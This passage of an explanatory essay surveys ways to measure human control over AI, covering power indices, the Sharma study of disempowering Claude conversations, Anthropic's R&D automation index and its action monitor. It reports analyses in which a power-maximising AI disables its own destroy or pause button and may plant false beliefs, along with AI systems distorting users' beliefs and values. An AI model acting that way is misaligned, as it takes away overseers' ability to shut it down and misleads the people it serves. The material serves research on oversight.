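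The mathematics alone also does not show that the end state is permanent. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux gives three reasons why it might be: the AIs would have to agree to hand power back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from many institutions would be costly and complex. Only the first follows from the coalitions, and only if people obey the rules that define them. The other two are claims about institutions and need separate evidence.

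### Who could observe a decisive coalition?

For a committee with a written quota, anyone can work out the decisive coalitions from the rules. Elsewhere they are hard to observe, because whether a coalition is decisive depends on what would happen in situations that may never occur. If Ana, Ben and Carla support a policy and it passes, an observer can't tell from the record whether Ana and Ben could have passed it without Carla. To list the minimal coalitions for a six-month pause in deploying AI, an analyst would have to judge which groups of firms and governments could make the pause hold if all their members agreed, and whether each group could still do so without one of its members.

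The number of possible coalitions also grows quickly with the size of the group. A group of 9 has 512 subsets, and a group of 50 has more than a quadrillion. When all members have equal votes, a simple formula covers every subset, but in a ministry that runs on habit and personal authority, researchers might have to investigate each one separately.

Boudreaux suggests quantities that are easier to observe, such as how much time people have to make a decision and whether an AI handles one task or many. These are signs of who decides, but nobody could calculate a minimal coalition from them. In June 2026 he said he and his colleagues were still developing "agency audits", which would assess how a new AI model affects human decision-making in different settings.

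### Empowerment as channel capacity

Other indices do not require a group decision. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed one in 2005 under the name "empowerment". Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, describe it as the channel capacity between a person's actions and the states of the environment. Channel capacity comes from telecommunications, where it is the most information that a sender can get through a noisy line. Here the action is what the person sends, and the state of the world is what arrives:

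E = max [H(S) − H(S | A)]

H(S) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the resulting state before one knows the action, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the action. The maximum is over all the probability distributions the person could use to choose her actions.

Suppose a lift has four buttons, each of which reliably leads to a different floor. A passenger's empowerment is then log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If all four buttons lead to the same floor, her empowerment is zero. If there are two buttons and each leads to the wrong floor 10 per cent of the time, it is 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit if both were reliable.

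The index does not depend on whether she knows what each button does. If the buttons were unlabelled, she would not know which one to press for the floor she wants, but her empowerment would still be 2 bits because her choice would still determine where she ends up. The same problem arises with the universal remote control in the previous section. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, likewise object that the measure has no clear interpretation in terms of reaching goals.

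It also weights all outcomes equally, so a tenant who can paint her wall any of 1,000 shades has about 10 bits, while a citizen who can choose between war and peace has 1.

Channel capacity is hard to compute outside simple examples. Heitzig and Potham describe two substitutes that other researchers have used for AI assistants. Du and colleagues measured how much the final states vary when an agent acts at random, and Myers and colleagues trained a model to represent states and used those representations to approximate the capacity.

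### Turner's POWER

The AI researcher Alexander Turner and his colleagues defined a measure called POWER, in work first circulated in 2019, to study why AI systems with very different goals might all try to gain power. It is the average value that an agent could achieve from its present state if someone drew its goal at random. Each goal is a reward function, which gives every state a number for how desirable it is. In symbols,

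POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

where R(s) is the reward in the present state, V*(s) is the total future reward under the best possible plan, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that each step into the future has relative to the one before. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward that the agent gets just for being where it is, and the fraction in front puts the result on the same scale as a single reward.

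Suppose an agent can move to any of k rooms and must then stay there, and each room's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The agent picks the best room, so its POWER is that room's average reward, k/(k + 1). POWER is 0.5 with one room, 0.67 with two, and 0.8 with four. Going from four rooms to 1,000 raises it only to 0.999, because the first few rooms probably already include a good one.

Unlike channel capacity, POWER takes goals into account, but someone has to choose the distribution from which those goals are drawn. If most of the goals concerned food, a well-stocked kitchen would give an agent a lot of power. POWER also assumes that the agent always finds the best plan. This simplification is useful in a theorem about very capable AI, but it would overstate the power of an official with two minutes to read a file. The definition suits small formal worlds in which someone has written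 down every state and every possible move.

### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham wanted a measure that includes goals but allows for human mistakes. They designed it as something for an AI system to increase, rather than as a statistic about societies. The formula for one person is

W = log₂ (V₁ᶻ + V₂ᶻ + … + Vₙᶻ)

Each V is the probability that the person would reach a particular goal if she had it. The probability depends on what she knows, how often she makes mistakes, and how everyone else, including the AI, behaves. The exponent z determines how much more a reliable option counts than an unreliable one. The sum covers all the goals she might have, so nobody has to know what she actually wants.

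If she can choose between two certain outcomes, both probabilities are 1. With z = 2 the sum is 2, and W is 1 bit. Suppose she instead chooses between two coin tosses, each with two possible outcomes that the other toss does not have. She can reach any of four outcomes, but each only with probability ½. The sum is 4 × ¼, or 1, so W is 0. With z = 1 the sum would be 2 and W would be 1 bit, the same as for the reliable choice between two outcomes.

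W can also be negative. If four outcomes each happen with probability ¼ whatever she does, the sum is ¼ and W is −2 bits. If the outcome is certain and she cannot change it, W is 0. The well-served citizen from the previous section, who can count on her schools and hospitals but has no influence on them, would score 0 for those services. Someone who also had no influence, but whose services depended on a lottery, would score below 0.

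When people make mistakes, giving them more options can lower W even as it raises their channel capacity. Heitzig and Potham assume that people usually choose the option that serves their goal, but err more often as the number of options grows. At one moderate error level, W peaks at 2.4 bits with about 19 options, when a person picks correctly 53 per cent of the time. With 1,000 options, she would pick correctly only 2 per cent of the time and W would fall to −1.4 bits. The same increase in options would raise her channel capacity from 4.2 bits to 10, if each option reliably did what it was supposed to.

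They tested the measure in a small simulated grid with one robot and one human. A locked door that the human could not open blocked the way, and the robot did not know where the human wanted to go. The robot learned by trial and error to take actions that increased the human's power. In all five training runs it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that a computer can calculate the measure in a small world and that increasing it can lead to helpful behaviour. The experiment involved no real people, and its list of possible goals was complete by construction because it included every free cell of the grid.

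### From one person to many

Heitzig and Potham combine people's scores in a way that gives the most weight to those with the least power. In their 2026 version, the total for a population is

P = −log₂ (2^(−ξW₁) + 2^(−ξW₂) + … )

where ξ, a positive number, determines how strongly the total protects the weakest. Suppose ten people have 3 bits each and ξ is 1. Then P is −0.32. If nine of them fall to zero and the tenth rises to 40 bits, the average rises from 3 bits to 4, but P falls to −3.17. An index of this kind would register the ten directors who take control of a country's AI systems, as an average might not.

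The protection is weaker in a large population. With ξ = 1, taking away one person's last choice between two options outweighs any gain to one other person who also started with 1 bit, but P can still rise if several others gain enough. Heitzig and Potham prove that the loss outweighs any gains to up to 2^ξ − 1 others. In a country of fifty million people who all start with 1 bit, protecting each person against the combined gains of everyone else would require ξ ≈ 25.6.

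P also falls when the population grows. It is −0.32 for ten people with 3 bits each and −1.32 for twenty, even though each person has the same power. This does no harm if an AI uses P to choose between actions that affect the same people, but a statistical office that published P every year would report a decline in any growing country unless it corrected for population size.

The 2025 paper describes the choice of the logarithm as somewhat arbitrary. In August 2026 Heitzig and Potham replaced much of that choice with axioms, conditions that they think any reasonable measure should meet, and proved which formulas satisfy them. One axiom is that if a person's life has two independent parts, her total power should be the sum of her power in each. Logarithms have this property. If she can reach 4 goals at work (2 bits) and 8 at home (3 bits), she can reach 32 combinations (5 bits). Another axiom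 is that moving probability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one should increase her power, which requires z to be greater than 1.

The axioms still leave important choices open. A person who can reach two goals with certainty has 1 bit of power for every z. Someone who can reach any of ten goals with probability ½ has 1.32 bits if z is 2, but −0.68 if z is 4, so the choice of z determines which of them has more power. Heitzig and Potham argue that 2 is a natural value, but the axioms allow any value above 1. The axioms also permit several formulas for the probabilities. They use the simplest, which they call a pragmatic choice.

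The 2026 paper also aggregates power over time and across uncertain futures. The full measure has six settings that depend on value judgments, including how much the near future counts compared with the distant future. Two governments that chose different settings could disagree about whether human power had risen, even if they used the same data. They could at least see which settings they disagreed on, which is harder when the disagreement is about what "power" means.

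### A person with 1,000 wishes

A hypothetical person has an AI that reliably grants any one of 1,000 requests. She knows what to ask for and makes no mistakes. Without the AI, she could achieve only four of the 1,000 things she can request.

| Measure | With the AI | Without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Penrose–Banzhaf index, if she alone decides what to request | 1 | 1 |
| Empowerment (channel capacity) | 10 bits | 2 bits |
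| POWER | 0.999 | 0.8 |
| W | 10 bits | 2 bits |

While the AI works, she scores high on every measure, and none of the scores reflects her dependence on it. A chance of failure hardly changes this. If the AI refused one request in ten, W would fall from 10 bits to 9.7.

In RAND's terms, the result depends on whether the AI counts as a decision-maker. If it is a tool, she alone is decisive. If it can refuse, anything beyond the four things requires both of them to agree, so the smallest decisive coalition for those requests is her and the AI. An analyst would need to know whether the AI can refuse, and could not learn this from a record in which it has always obeyed.

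An AI that tried to maximise this measure could make her more dependent on it. Heitzig and Potham analyse a system with a pause button and a destroy button. For most settings, the system disables the destroy button, because destroying the system would permanently remove the power she gains from its help. It usually leaves the pause button working, but disables that too if its help adds enough to her power. The more she relies on the system, the less able she may be to switch it off, which counts as protecting her under this measure.

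Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that reducing dependence would need an additional change. They suggest making the AI assume that, with some small probability, it will start to act at random or even to minimise human power. It would then have a reason to leave people able to cope without it. Analysts could use the same idea to measure dependence by calculating W with and without the AI. In this example, W is 10 bits with the AI and 2 bits without it, and the difference of 8 bits is a measure of dependence.

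That difference alone would not establish a loss of control. Someone whose heating, lights and water pump all run on electricity would also lose many of her options in a power cut. If the AI user had four options before the AI arrived and would still have those four without it, she has gained 996 and lost nothing. If she used to have 100 and has forgotten how to do 96 of them, the AI has replaced abilities she once had. On Pettit's account, it also matters whether someone could withdraw the AI at will, which the 8 bits do not measure.

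Relative disempowerment would not lower her score either, since she could keep her 10 bits while AI systems and their owners gained far more. Heitzig and Potham expect that a system that increases human power might inadvertently gain even more for itself, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. They leave open whether this is a problem if human power is also rising. For Kulveit and colleagues it could be a problem, so an index of gradual disempowerment would have to include what AI systems can bring about as well as what people can.

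Finally, W does not change if the AI persuades her to want different things, because the sum covers every goal she might have. This avoids the problem with satisfaction surveys, but it also means she could lose her agency without W changing. Heitzig and Potham warn that an AI using their measure might deliberately give people false beliefs about one another's behaviour if that helped those people reach more goals.

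### The missing lists and the missing model

A committee's rules supply everything the voting indices need: members vote yes or no, proposals pass or fail, and the quota links the two. The programmers of the simulated grid specified every move and every cell. No comparable lists exist for a society, because officials, voters and firms can take countless actions, and a new technology can create outcomes that nobody had thought to include.

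The score also depends on how the analyst describes the outcomes. If each of the 1,000 requests came in a red and a blue version, and the analyst counted them separately, the person's score would rise by 1 bit with no real change in her life. Comparing scores over time is safer than comparing scores from different analysts, if the list of outcomes stays the same. But a fixed list would gradually go out of date, and each revision would shift the scores for reasons unrelated to human control, much as a new calibration scale shifts carbon dioxide readings.

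Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving the list of possible human goals from the representations that large language models have learned. That would be practical, but an AI system would then supply part of the standard for judging AI's effects on people. Heitzig and Potham recognise the wider risk that a convenient but inaccurate model of the world, or a badly chosen set of goals, could lead to wishful thinking, and call for independent teams to look for such faults.

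The model is the harder part. To calculate V for a citizen who wants a law repealed, a researcher would need the probability that she succeeds, given how parties, courts, companies, other voters and AI systems would all respond. A reliable model of that kind would be close to the missing law of human control. Climate scientists also depend on models for their fingerprints, but they can check those models against more than a century of temperature records. To check a model of human control the same way, researchers would need records of what people tried to achieve and how often they succeeded.

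A single institution comes closer to meeting these requirements. A benefits office, for example, has a limited number of possible decisions, a written appeal procedure, and records of which appeals changed the result. Researchers could estimate a claimant's chance of getting a wrong decision reversed, before and after the office adopts an AI system, and put those probabilities into W. The result would apply only to that office and to the outcomes the researchers chose to list.

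## Indicators gathered from real societies

Researchers could calculate a score like W from a benefits office's records, but no comparable records exist for a whole society. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose indicators for the economy, culture and politics, most of them simple shares and counts. An indicator is useful only if somebody collects it and a change in it reliably means that people have gained or lost control.

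### The measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose

One proposed economic indicator is AI's share of gross domestic product (GDP), counted separately from the shares of labour and capital. National accounts have no such category. If an insurer replaces 100 claims handlers with software, their wages disappear from labour income, and the money becomes profit for the insurer and its software supplier. A statistician would have to decide how much of that money to attribute to AI and how much to the insurer's brand, data and remaining staff.

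The AI share could grow without humans losing control. Citizens might own the AI companies through a public fund, tax them heavily and still be able to vote for a government that restricts them. Control could also fall while the share stayed small, because software that drafts every decision in a ministry might cost very little.

Statistical offices already publish labour's share of income, which Kulveit and colleagues put at about 60 per cent over the past century. A fall would reduce people's influence as workers and, if nothing replaced their wages, as customers. But the series counts a chief executive's salary as labour income and the dividends in a nurse's pension fund as capital income, so it cannot show how many people have influence.

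Kulveit and colleagues also propose measuring the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. No official statistics track this, and the result would depend on which decisions count as major. An airline's software might set 100,000 fares a day while its board decides once a year which routes to fly. Software makes nearly all the decisions if fares count, but none if only routes count, even when the board always adopts the route plan that an AI recommends.

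One proposed measure for culture is the share of widely consumed content created mainly by people rather than AI. Jancer, in *Over 50% of New Online Articles Are Being Cranked Out by AI*, reports a study by the firm Graphite, which found that slightly more AI-generated than human-written articles appeared on the web in November 2024. The study counted published articles, which can differ enormously from what people read. If 1,000 AI-written articles had ten readers each and one human-written article had a million, AI would account for 99.9 per cent of the articles but only about 1 per cent of the reading.

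The *Dead Internet Tracker*, a public website, tracks the share of pages written wholly or partly by AI in monthly samples from Common Crawl, an archive of the web. It also counts the people who edit English Wikipedia each month and the questions posted on Stack Overflow, where programmers help one another. Neither count requires guessing whether a machine wrote a text. But a programmer who gets a good answer from a chatbot has no reason to post a question, so a fall in questions may mean that programmers are solving their problems faster.

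Kulveit and colleagues suggest the complexity of legislation as a political indicator of whether people can still understand the laws they live under. There is no agreed measure of complexity, though anyone can count a law's words and cross-references. Tax codes were too complicated for most citizens long before AI, and an AI that explains them well could improve people's understanding even as the codes grew longer. Conversely, a one-sentence law stating that a ministry's software will decide who receives a benefit would score as very simple.

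Other political changes are easier to document as individual cases than to measure. The *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup*, by one of Kulveit's co-authors, includes Albania's appointment of an AI minister and argues that companies are already turning their economic interest in AI into political influence. Such cases can show that a mechanism exists, but not how common it is, because nobody keeps a list of governments that considered handing a task to AI and decided against it.

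### What the published series count

Most existing data series measure AI use. The share of firms telling the US Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both August 2026). The Bureau counts a firm the same way whether one employee uses a chatbot to edit emails or software has replaced half of its managers.

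Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab publishes a wider collection of indicators on three dashboards, which MeriTalk SLG's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Launches AI Economic Indicators Platform* describes. One tracks jobs every month using anonymised records from the payroll company ADP, one tracks the use of AI by workers and firms, and one examines whether advances in AI are transforming the economy. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) says the lab aims to make AI's economic effects visible. This aim differs from measuring who is in control, although a sharp fall in employment would matter for both.

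One public dashboard, Joep Storm's *Tracking AI Influence*, directly concerns gradual disempowerment. It gathers indicators of AI's influence on the economy, culture and society, along with related news. But AI's influence can grow without human influence shrinking. For example, if a town's doctors and their diagnostic software both become better at preventing deaths, both have more influence on the town's health than before.

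Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, publishes data that separate automation from augmentation in how people use its AI. In September 2025 it reported that 77 per cent of business use through its programming interface followed automation patterns, compared with about 50 per cent of use on the Claude.ai website. According to Poleg's *AI at Work*, automation includes "directive" conversations, in which the user hands over a whole task, and "feedback loops", in which the user mainly reports the results of trying Claude's work. Augmentation includes conversations in which the user and Claude refine the work together. Poleg warns against applying the figures to all workers or to other AI systems.

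The division between automation and augmentation is more informative than a yes or no, but it still does not separate gaining control from losing it. A company that translates its manuals automatically is automating a task, but may lose no control that anyone values. A manager who discusses a redundancy plan with Claude for two hours and ends up adopting Claude's priorities as her own would count as augmentation.

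### How much of its AI research Anthropic says Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced a measure of how much of its own AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the measure's scale, which comes from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where no AI is involved, to AL5, where AI works without any human involvement. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, called "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

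Claude led 26 per cent of the measured work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work had reached at least AL3, and none had reached AL5.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains how Anthropic arrived at these numbers. The company sampled its internal records from July 2026, including Slack messages, and extracted about 15,000 tasks. It arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude then studied how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

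The 26 per cent figure counts work that has crossed the threshold for AL4, so its rise from under 1 per cent does not mean that Claude's contribution grew more than 26-fold. Suppose that in February Claude could do 70 per cent of a typical task before it needed help, that AL4 required 80 per cent, and that by August Claude could do 85 per cent. The share of work at AL4 would jump from zero to nearly 100 per cent, although Claude's part in each task had grown by only about a fifth. Publishing the average level beside the 26 per cent would show whether something like this had happened.

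A share of tasks also gives no extra weight to the tasks that determine the others. Deciding which model to train next might be one task among thousands, but whoever decides it influences most of the rest. If researchers kept such decisions and left the execution to Claude, each of them could direct more work than before, and both the index and their influence would rise. If they gave up only those decisions, the index would hardly change.

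A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that even if AI wrote 90 per cent of a company's code, engineers would probably become less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with little value. The share of output that AI produces can therefore greatly overstate how much difference AI makes.

According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Anthropic would like other AI companies to publish comparable figures. For now, the index covers only one company, whose staff use AI far more than most people do, so it may be an early sign of what happens elsewhere or a poor guide to it.

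### The study of 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (January 2026, later presented at ICML 2026), by Mrinank Sharma and three co-authors, looks for disempowerment itself instead of counting AI use. Sharma and Miles McCain worked at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Under one definition, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements do not reflect her own values, or her actions conflict with those values. The accompanying example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might persuade her that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her into putting economic growth above nature when she would not otherwise. Or she might understand the facts and care about the forest, but send the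 planners an AI-written letter that misstates her position.

This definition concerns what happens to a person within her circumstances, however limited they are. A prisoner who understands her situation and acts on her own values is empowered in this sense. Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment could therefore occur with or without much situational disempowerment. They suggest the two could be linked if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone and the AI distorts what those teams value. An increasing amount of important work would then fail to reflect human values, even while people still did part of it.

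A conversation rarely reveals someone's real values, so the study mostly measures "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead to one of the three distortions. Sharma and colleagues randomly sampled 1,499,397 Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filtered out clearly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, the rating would be mild if Claude failed to correct a mistaken statistic and severe if it confirmed a delusion about a government plot.

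The study also used the model to look for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written for her. The rates of severe potential for distorted value judgements and actions come from Anthropic's summary of the study, *Disempowerment patterns*.

| Distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% (1 in 1,300) | 0.048% |
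| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

Signs of distorted actions were slightly more common than cases with severe potential for them, because the model also checked moderate cases for signs. These signs probably understate the problem, since a user who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to mention it.

The sample contains about 1,140 conversations with severe belief distortion. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. The rate might differ for other assistants, because they behave differently and attract different users.

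Moderate or severe disempowerment potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 per cent, compared with less than 1 per cent in those about software development. Users mostly asked for the answers Claude gave them, such as who was right in a quarrel or what to write to a former partner, and seldom objected to them. Anthropic describes this as people voluntarily giving up judgement and Claude obliging. It is hard to tell from a transcript whether someone who does this has lost control or is exercising it.

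The precision of the rates is doubtful because severe cases are so rare. To check the ratings, a person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the same level in 74 per cent of the 350 comparisons and was within one level in 96 per cent. That is reasonable agreement for judgements of this kind, but 50 conversations are too few to reveal a small rate of false alarms. If Claude wrongly rated 1 in 200 of the 110,233 remaining conversations as severe for beliefs, that would produce about 550 false cases, nearly half of those reported. The study probably also missed some real cases, because in a separate test the first filter discarded about 12 per cent of the conversations with moderate or severe potential. Sharma and colleagues say that the study does not provide high-precision estimates.

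### A rising trend without a known cause

One week of conversations cannot show a trend, and Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. Sharma and colleagues therefore used the same system to rate more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which Anthropic keeps for longer. Moderate or severe potential became more common over the year and rose sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. Signs that distortions had actually happened also became more common in the summer, then declined towards the end of the period.

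The increase followed the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The new models may have contributed to it, but it developed over several months, and a change caused by the models alone should have appeared more abruptly. Personal topics became more common in the sample, but this can't be the whole explanation because the rates rose within those topics too. Users also disclosed more personal difficulties. They might have been more vulnerable than before or more comfortable talking about it, or a different group of people might have started giving feedback.

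Improvements in Claude could have produced part of the trend even if its effect on people did not change. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 500 are complaints about simple failures and 20 have disempowerment potential. The rate is 2 per cent. If a better model eliminates 400 of the complaints, 600 rated conversations remain, and the same 20 make up 3.3 per cent.

Sharma and colleagues say that they cannot attribute the increase to any single cause. In climate science terms, even the detection is incomplete. The published uncertainty ranges cover sampling error, but one year of data cannot show how much the rate varies on its own. A ten-year record of normal variation would make it possible to judge whether the increase in June 2025 was unusual.

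In the same feedback, users approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than average. Anthropic reports that approval fell below average when there were signs that people had acted on distorted values or on advice that conflicted with their own values, but stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them. Regret can therefore reveal some losses, but not when people don't know they have been misled.

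### Adoption is not the same as disempowerment

Measures of AI adoption don't distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. For example, two hospitals that use AI for 80 per cent of their diagnoses would get the same score even if doctors in one treat more patients, understand the recommendations and regularly correct them, while doctors in the other have ninety seconds per case and sign whatever appears on the screen. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* makes this objection to many of the existing proposals. Kulveit and colleagues list the same distinction as a question for research.

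Adoption figures still have some use despite this objection, because low adoption limits how much direct displacement there can be. If no hospital used AI, AI could not have displaced any doctors. High adoption shows only where displacement could have happened, so researchers need other evidence to tell whether it did.

One possible indicator is the override rate, which is how often people reject an AI system's recommendations. In his RAND interview, Boudreaux also suggests tracking how much time people have for each decision, which helps to interpret override rates. A doctor who rejects few recommendations may agree with them if she has twenty minutes for each case, but she is less likely to have checked them if she has ninety seconds.

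Anthropic publishes something close to an override rate for its own AI agents, programs that carry out research and engineering tasks. According to Mint, about 30,000 of them were working at any one time in August 2026 on the company's most-used internal platform. A monitor examined every action before it took effect and blocked about 1 in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in a month with over a billion decisions. The low rate could mean that the agents rarely did anything dangerous or that the monitor missed most of what they did. The monitor is also software, and a second automated system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, of which only about 50 reach a person. The block rate is therefore a poor measure of how much control people have, although the review process shows that they rely on software to choose what they see.

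Planted errors could be used to test how well the monitoring works. Anthropic could mix 1,000 dangerous actions into simulated work and count how many the monitor stopped, then run a similar test on the people who review the 50 transcripts. However, a commenter on *A few quick thoughts* notes that testers tend to plant the kinds of error they expect and can easily define. Testers also have to know that the planted answer is wrong. This is easy for an invoice with the wrong total, but hard for a research result that no person can check, which is where human control would be most in doubt. Reviewers who know about the tests may also pay closer attention than usual during them.

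Interviews can reveal things that counts miss. An official could explain that he approves every recommendation because his manager asks for a written justification whenever he rejects one. In that case he has lost control because of the office rules, and better software would not restore it. But interviews are slow, and a few dozen in one ministry can't provide monthly data for a whole country. The official also can't describe options that the software never showed him.

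Self-reports are cheap enough to collect from thousands of people. A survey could ask workers every year whether they feel able to reject an AI's suggestion. The answers need to be treated with caution because, as Boudreaux says, losing agency might feel like a relief. People are also poor judges of how AI affects their own work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, criticises Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which cites earlier METR research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys.

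*A few quick thoughts* also suggests testing whether people can predict what a system will do. An artist who can produce the picture she has in mind has more control than one who types a request and picks the best of twenty unexpected images. Researchers could ask both artists to describe the result in advance, then compare each description with the finished picture. But predicting an outcome isn't enough to show control, because someone may know exactly when her benefits will stop and be unable to prevent it.

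A statistical office could combine these methods. It could use adoption figures to list the public offices that rely on AI, choose 100 of them at random each year, and plant the same kinds of error in each. The share of planted errors that reviewers stopped would be an annual indicator with a known sampling error. Interviews at the lowest-scoring offices could then show whether the cause was lack of time, lack of skill or fear of the consequences. This indicator would cover only one part of human control, the ability to catch errors, but a fall in it would be hard to dismiss as people simply using a convenient tool.

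### When the observers are part of the system

A thermometer slightly changes what it measures. A cold one takes some heat from a cup of tea, so it reads a little below the tea's original temperature. Physicists can calculate the error, reduce it with a smaller thermometer and compare the result with a different instrument. The reading also does not affect how hot the next cup will be.

Survey respondents may have learned what they know about AI from AI systems. If an assistant persuaded its users that machines make fairer decisions than officials, those users might report that they were well represented even if they no longer had any influence. Surveying more people would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias. Comparing users with people who rarely use AI would help while enough such people exist. But the two groups would differ in age, income and work, and even people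 who rarely use AI would read news and talk to friends influenced by the same systems.

Human ratings can also change how AI systems behave. Developers use them to train "preference models", programs that predict which responses people will like, and then train assistants to produce responses that score well. If people approve of answers that encourage dependence, this could produce more such answers. Sharma and colleagues tested a standard Anthropic preference model on 360 artificial conversations designed to provoke disempowering responses. When the researchers selected the response it scored highest from up to 32 candidates, the share of disempowering responses did not change substantially. This suggests that training with the model would not make the problem much worse or correct it. The result is uncertain because the AI used to grade the responses sometimes graded similar ones differently.

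AI models also do much of the rating. In both the Sharma study and Anthropic's research index, Claude models evaluate the behavior of other Claude models. If they all classify a certain kind of flattery as harmless, one will produce it and another will fail to flag it. V-Dem's expert ratings have a similar weakness, since its statistical model can't detect a mistake that all the experts share. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the human ratings in the Sharma study about as often as Claude Opus 4.5 did, but two models from the same company are hardly independent raters.

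A rater that changes over time creates another problem. Anthropic releases new models several times a year, and a newer Claude might assign AL4 to work that an older one would have placed at AL3. The index would then rise even if nobody had changed how they worked. Sharma and colleagues avoided this by rating the whole year of feedback with one system. A decade-long series would need a stable reference. One solution is to have the old and new models rate the same tasks whenever the model changes, and then adjust the earlier values, as scientists do when they change the calibration scale for carbon dioxide. This shows only how the two models differ, so people would still have to check which was right.

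AI developers also own most of the data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the direct evidence has to come from inside companies like Anthropic. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the existing evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* observes that the data infrastructure needed to track AI's impact is struggling to keep pace with the technology.

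The companies' numbers may still be accurate. Anthropic published a study that found its own product misled some users, which a company interested only in its reputation could have kept private. But Anthropic also decides which numbers to release and when to stop releasing them. A high automation index may impress investors, and a low rate of disempowerment may reassure customers, so the company has a financial interest in both results. In climate science, two networks run by different countries measure carbon dioxide, so comparing them would reveal a serious error in either one. Sharma and colleagues have made their rating instructions public, so another company could apply them to its own chatbot. But an outsider can't repeat the original study without Anthropic's conversations.

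An outside team could check Claude's ratings with access to a small part of the data. The team would draw 300 of Anthropic's 15,000 tasks at random, read the records and assign the levels without seeing Claude's ratings. If every task counted equally and Claude's ratings were right, the team would usually find that Claude led between 21 and 31 per cent of the 300 tasks. A result of 10 per cent would mean that Claude and the human raters were applying the scale differently, and the tasks on which they disagreed would help to show why.

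## The counterfactual baseline for human control

An indicator such as the share of planted errors that officials catch can show a loss of control only by comparison with some other level, the baseline. Researchers could choose from four:

- a past level, which people had at some chosen date
- the no-AI path, meaning the level society would have reached by now without AI
- a comparison group, meaning a similar country, office or firm that does not use AI
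- an ideal level, which someone thinks people ought to have

A hypothetical ministry decides on housing grants. Ten years ago, people led 95 per cent of its decisions. The ministry then adopted AI, and people now lead 80 per cent. Without AI, the share would still have fallen to 85 per cent, because the ministry was already handing simple cases to fixed rules, such as refusing everyone above a certain income. At a similar ministry that uses no AI, people lead 88 per cent of decisions. A critic believes people should lead every decision.

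| Baseline | Level | Present share | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past level | 95% | 80% | 15 points |
| No-AI path | 85% | 80% | 5 points |
| Comparison group | 88% | 80% | 8 points |
| Ideal level | 100% | 80% | 20 points |

All four losses are correct, but each is useful for a different question. An applicant who wants a person to read her file cares about the 15 points, whatever caused them. A minister considering a ban on AI needs to know about the 5 points, because fixed rules would have caused the other 10 anyway. A loss can even become a gain when compared with the no-AI path. If budget cuts would have pushed the share down to 75 per cent without AI, AI has kept it 5 points higher, perhaps by doing paperwork and so leaving officials more time for decisions.

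Comparing the two ministries is an attempt to estimate those 5 points without knowing the no-AI path. The result is 8 points because the ministries also differ in other ways, such as how many fixed rules they use. The second ministry's starting point matters too. If people there once led 98 per cent of decisions, their share has fallen by 10 points without any AI, and the share in the first ministry has fallen by only 5 points more.

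The ideal level depends on values. Someone who thinks fixed rules treat applicants more equally than officials do might set the ideal at 70 per cent, and would conclude that people still make too many decisions.

### Why nobody can calculate society without AI

Climate scientists calculate their equivalent of the no-AI path by running a model without human influence, much as they do in control runs. They have only one planet to observe, just as social scientists have only one human society. But their models contain equations, based on the conservation of energy, mass and momentum, that describe how air and water move. Weather forecasters use the same physics and can check it against the next day's weather, which gives scientists good reason to trust the equations when they model a world that nobody has seen.

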